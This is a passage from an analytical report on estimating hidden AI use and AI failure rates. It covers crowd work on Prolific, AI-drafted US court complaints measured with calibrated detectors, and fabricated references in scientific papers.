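A list experiment protects people who fear that someone will learn their answer, but it doesn't help them remember what they did. According to *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013), the method assumes that everyone who has done the sensitive thing includes it in their count. This assumption fails if a worker has forgotten doing it, or distrusts the method and leaves it out. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*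 (2022) explains that researchers can't test the assumption statistically because they don't know the true answers.

The similarity of 11.3% and 14.2% is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right, because both would be too low by a similar amount if most of the missing users had forgotten. Forgetting probably mattered much less in Mississippi, where the interviewers reminded people about the referendum before asking how they had voted.

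The comparison was also too imprecise to rule out moderate concealment. The two figures differ by 2.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 8 points, calculated from the published intervals. Blair and colleagues compared lists with direct questions on many sensitive topics. Where researchers expected under-reporting, the direct questions gave estimates that were 3.5 points lower on average (the corrected figure in their *Errata*). The Prolific survey could easily have missed an effect of that size.

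Larger effects occur when the stakes are higher. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates, who could face expulsion for repeated cheating. The list experiment's estimate of cheating with AI was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

### The share of people and the share of work

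Most of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they used it on only one submission in 100. A failure rate per submission should be based on the share of submissions that were assisted. Using the share of workers instead would make AI look far too reliable. If AI introduced an error into 355 of the 7,100 assisted submissions, the true failure rate would be 5%. A researcher who knew only that 68.4% of the workers used ChatGPT might count all of those workers' submissions as AI-assisted. That would be about 488,000 submissions if users and non-users did equal amounts of work, and the measured failure rate would be 0.07%.

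ChatGPT use also varied widely between workers. The 21 heaviest users had its help on about 217 submissions each. Without them, the share of assisted submissions falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. Judging from the published percentages, even these workers seem to have used it on only about 5.5% of their submissions.

This concentration makes any estimate sensitive to a few people. If ten of the 21 had refused to share their records, the measured rate would have been about 0.7%. A failure rate based on these submissions would mostly reflect how carefully those 21 people check ChatGPT's answers. If a platform banned them, the overall failure rate could change sharply without any change in ChatGPT or in how the other workers used it.

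### What recipients did about assisted submissions

Researchers on Prolific can refuse to pay for bad work, but they approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. They also approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies that explicitly banned AI. The true number of banned uses was probably higher, because Sehgal and colleagues could identify a ban only if it appeared in the study's title or in the worker's chat.

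A list of rejected submissions would therefore be almost useless for tracking hidden AI use. It would include only about one in every 250 assisted submissions, and most of those rejections may be unrelated to AI, since researchers reject unassisted work nearly as often. But the 60 approvals are a small sample, and researchers could reject up to about 5% of banned uses and still plausibly approve 60 in a row.

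Researchers can approve work that they find suspicious. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected of using AI. Other researchers may also pay for suspicious answers and then leave them out of the analysis, to avoid a dispute they can't win. So although the payment records show that workers faced almost no penalty, they don't reveal how often researchers had doubts.

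Much of the AI use would have been hard to notice. In about 53% of the assisted submissions, participants used ChatGPT for help with choices, ratings or exact answers. Choices and ratings contain no writing style to examine, and Prolific's optional AI-text detector checks only open-ended answers.

### Other platforms, tasks and chatbots

The 1% figure applies to one platform and may be far too low for others. Xu and Malkin ran the same questionnaire on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older website for paid online tasks. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants of using AI, but 84% of those on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

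How often participants use AI also depends on the task. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), 168 Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts, which is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A classifier labelled 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text and 9% when they hadn't, which implies about a third overall. This is compatible with a rate of 1% across all studies, since most of them probably give participants less reason to use AI. The work of an office worker who writes reports all day may be more like the summarising task than the average Prolific study.

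The logs also cover only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. Any help from Gemini or Claude would make the true share of assisted submissions higher than the estimate. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users raises the estimate, because people who rarely use ChatGPT presumably use it on fewer studies. Sehgal and colleagues don't know which effect is larger.

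Browsing records can cover several chatbots. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used data from a panel of US households that let a company record all browsing on a computer in return for incentives. But a visit to a chatbot's website doesn't by itself show which piece of work the chatbot helped with, and AI use on a phone would be missing from these records.

Han and Hashimoto propose a way to measure AI use without collecting anyone's logs. An AI company would add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to everything its model writes. The watermark would be too weak to identify a single text reliably, but researchers could use it to estimate the share of AI-written texts in a large collection, much as they do with randomised response. In a test with 100 essays, the estimate was typically off by about 11 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a class where 10% of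 essays are AI-written from one where 50% are, but not to measure a rate as low as Prolific's 1%.

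## AI-drafted complaints in US courts

Few people tell a court that AI helped write their filing, and nobody has matched filings to chat logs, as Sehgal and colleagues did for work on Prolific. But most filings are public, so researchers can look for signs of AI in the text. Three studies from 2026 did this for complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. They ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The last figure is based on 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 13% to 24%.

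The complaints came from RECAP, a public archive of court documents that a browser extension collects when its users open them. These users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so the archive underrepresents complaints from self-represented litigants. If those litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the 18.0% figure is too low for federal complaints as a whole.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), from the University of Miami's Law & AI Lab, covers 12,842 federal complaints, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs. The complaints come from civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal laws. To detect AI text, Cohen-Sasson used three features of the prose instead of a commercial detector: how much sentence length varies (less in AI text), how often words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is (more in AI text). The study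 gave each complaint a percentile rank on each feature and flagged those whose ranks averaged above the 75th percentile.

Some people's writing resembled AI prose before chatbots existed, so Cohen-Sasson reports only the increase in the share of complaints flagged as AI-drafted after ChatGPT's release. The increase was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. The 13.9-point increase becomes 15.4 points with a looser cutoff and 10.3 points with a stricter one.

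Before ChatGPT, all three features were high in the same complaint 1.3 times as often as chance would predict, and afterwards 2.6 times as often. A single cause that changes all three at once would have this effect. This is more convincing evidence of AI drafting than the correlation of 0.94 between the flagged share and the number of ChatGPT users, because almost any two things that grew over those three years would correlate.

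The third study, Stanford University's *Detection Objection*, covers state courts, which handle nearly all US cases. It examined complaints in four of these courts and is summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. In Santa Clara County, California, almost none of the complaints from 2022 showed signs of AI drafting, but more than a third of those examined from 2026 did. The share was also more than a third in San Francisco, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), which notes that these figures exclude debt collection cases. The rise was steepest among self-represented plaintiffs. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third for lawyers, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay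 Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

| Study | Complaints | Method | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal, mostly by lawyers | Pangram | 18.0% in early 2026 |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal, self-represented, not on a form | Three features of style, minus the earlier baseline | 13.9% on average from December 2022 to September 2025 |
| Stanford HAI | Santa Clara County, without debt collection | Detectors calibrated on court filings | More than a third in 2026 |

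Much of the difference arises because the studies covered different filers and periods. The 13.9% average includes early 2023, when few plaintiffs used chatbots. Shah and Levy's figures for 2023 to 2025 average 5%, so self-represented plaintiffs probably used AI more than the lawyers who dominate the RECAP archive. It is harder to explain why about a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI, compared with 18.0% of complaints in the mostly lawyer-written federal sample. Lawyers in Silicon Valley may use AI more than others, or Pangram may have missed a lot of AI text in the federal complaints.

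### How the Stanford team calibrated its detectors

To turn a detector's score into a yes or no, someone must choose a threshold and other settings. In the Stanford study, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on the settings. Legal writing makes this problem worse because its narrow vocabulary and repeated standard passages leave fewer clues to who wrote it. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal text.

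To find out what a given score means for a court filing, the team needed filings whose origin it already knew.

1. For known AI text, it took nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations, using Charlotin's database.
2. For known human text, it assembled a set of controls, including filings from before ChatGPT. The team calls the combined collection PhantomDocket.
3. It ran detectors on both groups to see how their scores differed.
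4. It then used a method called ScoreMix to estimate what share of new complaints resembled the fake-citation filings more than the pre-ChatGPT ones.

This kind of method is a mixture estimate. Suppose a detector gives a high score to 80% of known AI filings and 5% of known human filings, and 35% of new complaints score high. The estimate is that AI wrote 40% of the new complaints, because a mixture of 40% AI and 60% human complaints would produce that result (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35%). This estimate applies to the group as a whole and doesn't identify which complaints AI wrote.

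Calibration also explains how 10% and 98% could both come from the same complaints. If a loose setting flags 98% of new complaints but also 96% of pre-ChatGPT ones, the 98% is almost meaningless. Researchers have also used mixture estimates outside the law. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes one that put the share of text substantially modified by AI at 6.5–16.9% in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release.

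### The correction for an imperfect test

When a detector gives only a yes or no, the same reasoning leads to a short formula. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. The flagged share is then:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

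Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table shows an invented detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, applied to 10,000 filings.

| True AI share | AI filings flagged | Human filings flagged | Flagged share | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 2.9% | 69% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 10.8% | 17% |
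| 40% | 3,600 | 120 | 37.2% | 3% |

In the first row, the 2% false-positive rate applies to 9,900 human filings, and there are only 100 AI filings to find, so the flagged share is nearly three times the true share. The formula corrects 2.88% to 1% only if the researcher knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. A researcher who assumed a rate of 1% would estimate the AI share at 2.1%, and one who assumed 3% would get a negative number. In the last row, the same two mistakes would hardly matter, giving estimates of 41% and 39%.

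Pangram flagged one of the 800 early complaints in Shah and Levy's sample, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, though a sample of that size can't rule out 0.7%. In 2023 it flagged only two complaints out of 200, and false positives could account for much of that. In 2026 it flagged 18% of complaints, and false positives could account for less than one percentage point of that share.

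The early complaints provide no evidence about what share of AI-drafted complaints Pangram catches, because AI wrote none of them. The corrected share for 2026 is about 18% if Pangram catches 97% of AI-drafted complaints, but 54% if it catches a third. Shah and Levy have good evidence that AI-drafted complaints are now common, but their 18.0% is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

Cohen-Sasson's 13.9% also needs a correction. Subtracting the earlier baseline removes the false positives and gives the formula's numerator, but that must still be divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the three features flagged 55% of AI-drafted complaints and 5% of human-written ones, the divisor would be 0.5 and the true share would be about 28%. Nobody can calculate the actual divisor without testing the features on complaints known to be AI-drafted.

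### The Georgetown critique

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy relied on a "proprietary black-box algorithm" and one accuracy study that contained no legal text. It cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. It adds that detectors do worse on texts that mix human and AI writing.

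The accuracy study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI versions in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI passages from any model. As Georgetown Law notes, none of the genres was legal writing.

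False positives are less of a worry, because Shah and Levy tested for them on legal text. Pangram flagged one in 800 complaints from before 2023, when non-native speakers were also filing. Lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so this is limited reassurance about self-represented people who write in a second language. Larger tests outside the law had similar results. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. A freely available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 7.9%, which is too many to estimate rare AI use reliably.

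The evidence on how often Pangram misses AI text is much less favourable. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that a recent version caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents, but did not test it on texts in which AI had put a person's ideas into words. Many AI-assisted complaints are probably written that way, with the plaintiff supplying the facts and the chatbot writing them up. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when it received text extracted from PDF files. Complaints also come as PDFs, but they contain far fewer symbols that extraction could garble.

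Rewriting can hide AI text as well. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked on passages altered by StealthGPT, a program that disguises AI writing. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that a similar treatment eliminated most high Pangram scores. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) found that the detectors of its time did poorly when AI had only polished a few words or sentences.

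These weaknesses make the 18.0% too low, so they don't support the suspicion that the trend is an artifact of the software. Georgetown Law also describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented litigants, but the sample included both groups and leaned towards people with lawyers. Its argument about why more people are suing without a lawyer is stronger. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases rose from about 11% of federal civil cases to 16.8% in 2025, and Georgetown Law points to household debt and weaker federal enforcement as other possible causes. Even if a complaint reads as though a chatbot wrote it, the plaintiff might have sued anyway.

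Even detectors with good test results can disagree about real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram, a rival detector, had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. A study of court complaints could therefore find a noticeably different share of AI-drafted complaints if it used a different detector.

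### AI filings that nobody caught

Stanford's calibration accounts for legal vocabulary, but its known AI filings all come from people caught submitting invented cases, so many of them probably pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it closely. If a lawyer uses AI but checks every citation and rewrites half the sentences, the complaint may look more like one from 2021 than like the filings in PhantomDocket.

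Suppose AI helped with 60 of a hypothetical 100 complaints, and the filers left 30 of those unedited and heavily edited the other 30. A detector with no false positives that catches 90% of the unedited complaints and 20% of the edited ones would flag 33. Researchers who calibrated it on unedited filings would assume a sensitivity of 90% and estimate an AI share of 33/0.9, or about 37%, instead of the true 60%. A finding of "more than a third" is therefore compatible with AI use in most complaints. Stanford HAI describes the team's estimates as conservative, which is consistent with an underestimate.

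The gap could also grow. The fake-citation filings come partly from older models, and the Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder as companies train models to imitate human writing. If people also edit more carefully, the estimated share could level off while actual use keeps rising.

Some errors would push the estimate up instead. A few of the known AI filings may contain human mistakes that a judge attributed to AI. If that were true of 10% of them, the apparent sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%, and the estimate would be about 11% too high. Human writing may also have changed since 2022, because people who read a lot of AI text pick up its phrases. Fabricated cases often appear in briefs, which argue about the law, whereas complaints mostly set out facts, and a detector calibrated on one type of document may perform differently on another.

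*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) has the same limit. It reports a false positive rate, measured on essays from before ChatGPT, but no rate of missed AI use, because nobody knew which later university applicants had used AI. To measure the rate of missed AI use in court complaints, researchers could ask lawyers to draft complaints with AI and edit them as they normally would, and then run a detector on the results.

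### Court rules that require disclosure

Some courts require filers to disclose AI use, which could in principle let researchers count AI-assisted filings instead of relying on detectors. The Northern District of Texas requires a statement on the first page of any such filing, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Browning (2025) reports that many federal trial judges have ordered lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes a November 2023 Fifth Circuit proposal that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that someone had reviewed everything it generated.

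New York's court system discourages disclosure requirements, and some courts have banned AI altogether. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require lawyers and self-represented filers to independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence, and that filers can lose their case if they don't. This rule may prevent errors, but it doesn't create a record of who used AI.

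Rules can also differ within a state. Denning notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that North Carolina's Supreme Court has no AI rule and that only one of the state's trial court districts, Cabarrus County, has adopted an order. Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Their claim may be too broad, since the R Street Institute attributes the variation mainly to orders by individual judges.

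Nobody appears to have measured how many filers obey these rules. Guo, a Harvard law student, keeps a public dashboard of AI rules in US courts, but it doesn't track filings. Shah and Levy concede that it is hard to tell how much the requirements constrain filers. Newspapers rarely disclose AI use, which is some reason to doubt that filers do.

A rough compliance rate would be easy to calculate in a court like the Northern District of Texas. If 2% of complaints carried the first-page AI disclosure and a detector study estimated that 18% were written with AI, about 11% of AI users would be complying. If the true share were 54%, fewer than 4% would be. The comparison would be imperfect, because someone who used AI only to search for cases might have to disclose it, but no detector could identify that use. Self-represented litigants may also never have heard of the rule.

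The disclosed filings would still be useful for calibrating a detector, because they are confirmed AI text and presumably many of the filers checked their work. If the detector caught 90% of the fake-citation filings but only 40% of the disclosed ones, researchers would know that it was missing careful AI use.

### Failures per AI-assisted filing

These shares help estimate the number of AI-assisted cases, the denominator that court trackers lack. Between May and October 2026, Charlotin's database gained about one US entry per 9,300 new court cases. If AI drafting occurred in 18% of those cases, that is one recorded failure per 1,700 AI-assisted cases. At 54%, it is one per 5,000. The uncertainty about AI use therefore changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of three. The uncertainty about how many fabrications go unrecorded is much larger. If courts recorded only one in 20 fabrications,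 the two estimates would become one failure per 84 AI-assisted cases and one per 250.

These conversions are rough because the shares come from complaints in federal courts, while the database covers every kind of filing in every kind of court. A case with a human-written complaint can also have AI-assisted briefs later, which would increase the number of AI-assisted cases and lower the rate.

Combining counts of different things can make a failure rate look much better founded than it is. Federal courts receive about 150,000 civil complaints a year, excluding those from prisoners, and 18% of that is 27,000. Liu and colleagues had counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by May 2026, partly from other trackers. Those filings accumulated over several years and are not all complaints, so dividing 1,000 by 27,000 to get 3.7% does not give a valid failure rate.

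Checking the citations in flagged complaints would avoid this mismatch, but it would overstate the failure rate if the detector misses complaints from careful users. In the example with 60 AI-assisted complaints, suppose 4% of the unedited ones and 0.5% of the edited ones contain a fabricated citation. The true failure rate is 2.25%. Of the 33 flagged complaints, 27 are unedited, so the measured rate is about 3.4%.

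Cohen-Sasson's results suggest two more reasons why the recorded rate for AI-drafted complaints may mislead. Among complaints not on a form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. With more citations that could be fabricated, the flagged complaints would have a higher rate per complaint even if the rate per citation were the same. The flagged cases also more often ended before the defendant had answered the complaint (48% against 39%). A defendant who never has to respond has little reason to look up the citations, so trackers may be less likely to record fabrications in these complaints.

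The shares are more useful for comparing groups. Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the US entries in Charlotin's database but file only about 17% of federal civil cases. Per case, they appear about 7.3 times as often as people with lawyers. But if 72% of self-represented litigants and 33% of lawyers use AI, as in Santa Clara, the ratio per AI-assisted case falls to about 3.4. This calculation applies one county's AI use to federal cases and ignores differences in how closely anyone checks each group's filings. Even so, it suggests that more frequent AI use could explain much of why self-represented litigants make up most of the US entries.

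## Fabricated references in scientific papers

Researchers who study court complaints have to infer AI use from writing style. Scientific references are easier to check, because researchers can look up whether a cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They measured how many references matched no known publication, treating the rate from before ChatGPT's release as ordinary error and the increase since then as AI fabrication. They didn't need authors to admit using AI.

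### Matching 111 million references

The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal to review them. PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles, and the team used a random 10% of the recent ones. Each reference went through up to five steps.

1. Software extracted the reference and picked out its title.
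2. The team searched for the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic work. This left 4.9% of references unmatched.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. That left 2.33%.
4. The team extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which left 1.54%.
5. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing a work with the same title.

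The references that failed all these searches were not necessarily fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, began with 464 suspect references, and manual checks confirmed only 30 as fabricated. Automatic checkers also raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 71 real references and 33 problematic ones. The most cautious checker wrongly flagged 20 of the real references and missed 15 of the problematic ones, while the worst flagged 53 of the real ones.

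Zhao and colleagues therefore don't try to say which references are fabricated. They estimate how many there are from the excess:

excess = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

For arXiv in August 2025, they estimated an excess of 0.39 percentage points, or 3,353 references, which implies that the month's papers contained about 860,000 references. If, for example, 1.00% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.39% did in August 2025, ordinary error would explain about 8,600 of that month's 11,950 unmatched references, and the other 3,350 would be the estimated number of AI fabrications. These two rates are invented, but the difference between them matches the paper's estimate. The actual calculation applies the same principle using a regression over many months.

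| Collection | References checked | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. Their data stop in August, so they assumed that the trends continued to the end of the year. If the last four months each matched August, those months would account for about a third of the total. The PubMed Central count also appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample, because 0.27% of the references in an average month's sample would be fewer than 1,000. This scaling is reasonable for a random sample, but it means that most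 of the 146,932 references were projected rather than observed.

### Other possible causes of the increase

The subtraction is valid only if the ordinary unmatched rate would have stayed the same without AI. In the arXiv example, if that rate had risen from 1.00% to 1.10% for some other reason, the estimate of AI fabrications would fall by a quarter, to about 2,490. The same rise would roughly halve the bioRxiv estimate but make little difference to SSRN's.

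The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 in all four collections, which suggests that human error doesn't change much from year to year. People also seem to rarely invent references. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* notes that humans can make up citations, but its authors know of no reported cases. But the mix of authors has changed. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv authors with fabricated references had published 62% less before 2023 than comparable authors, and had since increased their output about twice as much. If inexperienced authors also garble more titles by hand, ordinary errors would have risen too. AI could also reduce ordinary errors by correcting typos, in which case the subtraction would miss some fabrications.

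The unmatched rate could also climb in the most recent months, even if nobody invented references, because databases take time to list new publications. A search would be more likely to miss a real work cited in August 2025 than one cited in 2021. This delay is a less convincing explanation for a steep rise that began in mid-2024, more than a year before the data end.

The names in the unmatched references are better evidence of AI fabrication. The real researchers named in them had 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable real references. A chatbot inventing a reference tends to attach a famous name, whereas real papers missing from the databases would probably come from obscure journals and less prominent authors. Papers on arXiv with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had more unmatched references.

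SSRN's rate of 1.91% is the highest of the four, but it may be the least reliable. At that rate, the estimated 767 fabrications imply only about 40,000 references in August 2025, about a tenth of SSRN's monthly average if its 26.8 million references cover the years since 2020. If the papers with reference data available that month were unusual, the rate may not apply to SSRN as a whole.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers to people who need publications, are harder to rule out. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use AI to produce these papers on a large scale. Their fabricated references may still be AI errors, but they reveal little about how often ordinary researchers unknowingly cite references that a chatbot made up. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references.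 On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

This pattern is evidence against mills that invent whole reference lists, but a mill could also mix a few fabricated references into a real list. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University described a possible example. Two authors' names appeared repeatedly on 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The papers covered unrelated fields and contained 15 fabricated references, an average of fewer than two each. In the arXiv and PubMed Central data, papers like these would look much like the work of careless individuals.

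### The Lancet study of biomedical papers

Topaz led another large audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the team examined 2.47 million open-access papers from PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

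One in 277 is 0.36% of papers, whereas the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues found for PubMed Central is a share of references. The two studies' results differ widely when converted to the same units, even though these percentages are close.

| PubMed Central papers | Lancet study, late 2025 | Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications per 10,000 references checked | 1.3 | 27 |
| Fabrications per 10,000 papers | 51 | about 1,390 |

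Most of this gap probably arises because the Lancet team could check only some references. Of 125.6 million references, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number the PubMed database assigns to each publication it lists. An invented paper has no such number, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached a different paper's number to it. The team then looked for mismatches between each reference and the paper its identifier led to.

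Fabricated references do sometimes carry identifiers that belong to unrelated articles. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers asked GPT-4o for literature reviews, and it invented 35 of 176 citations. It supplied DOIs, which are more widely used than PubMed identifiers, for 33 of the 35. Of these, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 didn't work. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that publishers or PubMed Central add most PubMed identifiers with matching software, and that the most blatant fakes are probably among the references without one. The commenter had searched reference lists for "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors and found more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a materials science paper outside the Lancet sample,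 with at least nine references that appeared to be invented.

The Lancet team also judged each reference, using several filters to avoid false alarms. In a human check, the system was 91% accurate. If that rate applies to the flagged references, about 360 of the 4,046 would be mistakes. But the team did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. If Zhao and colleagues' estimate is right, the Lancet audit recorded about one in 27 fabrications. Some of the excess that Zhao and colleagues found may have other causes, so the true number could be between the two estimates. It is probably closer to the higher one, because the identifier rule excludes so many of the references most likely to be fake.

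The Lancet study is more useful for the trend. If it missed the same share of fabrications each year, the tenfold rise it found in affected papers would still be correct. Both audits date the sharpest increase to mid-2024. Topaz attributed the timing partly to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers usually take from submission to publication. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which appear almost immediately. They suggest instead that chatbots' new search and research functions led more authors to collect references with AI. Neither team tested its explanation.

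Topaz's team also reports that review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers. Topaz points out that reviews have longer reference lists. If they contained 57% more references, the fabrication rate per reference would be about the same.

### Fabrications that moderators and reviewers miss

arXiv's moderators screen papers before posting, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, so they could compare the fabricated references that moderators stopped with those that got through. They estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation.

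If that share held in August 2025, submissions to arXiv contained about 4,255 fabricated references, of which 3,353 were posted and about 900 were stopped by moderators. An estimate based only on rejected manuscripts would make the total nearly five times too low and the rate nearly five times too high. In those manuscripts, 2.2% of references were fabricated, compared with about 0.47% across all submissions. The moderators rejected most of these papers for other faults, so a list of papers rejected for fake references would be even shorter. Badalova and Mayr note that arXiv has since begun to respond more rigorously, so the share that gets through may now be lower.

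Peer review removed even fewer. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. The survival rate for fabrications may be lower if many of the unmatched references were real works missing from the databases, which reviewers had no reason to remove. If half were real and 95% of those stayed in, about 76% of the actual fabrications would have survived. The 85.3% figure also leaves out preprints that no journal published. Computer science reviewers also missed fabrications in more than 100 papers accepted for the ACL 2026 conference, where organisers later found citations to non-existent work, according to Badalova and Mayr.

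When an editor does notice a fake reference, the public rarely finds out. Topaz became interested in the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He checked all the references, but a journal editor questioned one that the chatbot had added, and it turned out not to exist. The public knows about this only because he told the story. A spokesperson for the publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors if they contain suspicious references, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are suspicious. An author can then correct the references, or send the paper to a journal that checks less carefully.

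Corrections after publication are rarer still. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the Lancet study's authors works, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers at the time of the audit, which means they had acted on about 45. A tracker that relied on retractions and corrections, much as Charlotin's relies on court decisions, would therefore list at most one in 62 of the papers the audit found. Many of the papers were only months old, so some publishers may have needed more time.

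News-based trackers don't fill this gap. The OECD's incident monitor uses one entry, *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026), to cover all of the nearly 147,000 fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for 2025.

### How many scientists disclose their AI use

Most leading journals require authors to disclose AI use, but published papers seldom mention it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but the paper estimated that about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed such signs. AI writing grew just as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without.

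Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, found a smaller gap in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. A commercial detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles from January 2022 to March 2025, and only six of those 195 (3.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. Some of the 195 were probably written by people, because in the months before chatbots were common the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles per month. But it also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI help, perhaps because AI had changed little of their text.

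| Papers | Disclosed AI use | Showed signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | 0.43% | about 17% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, 2022 to early 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 0.2% | 2.7% |

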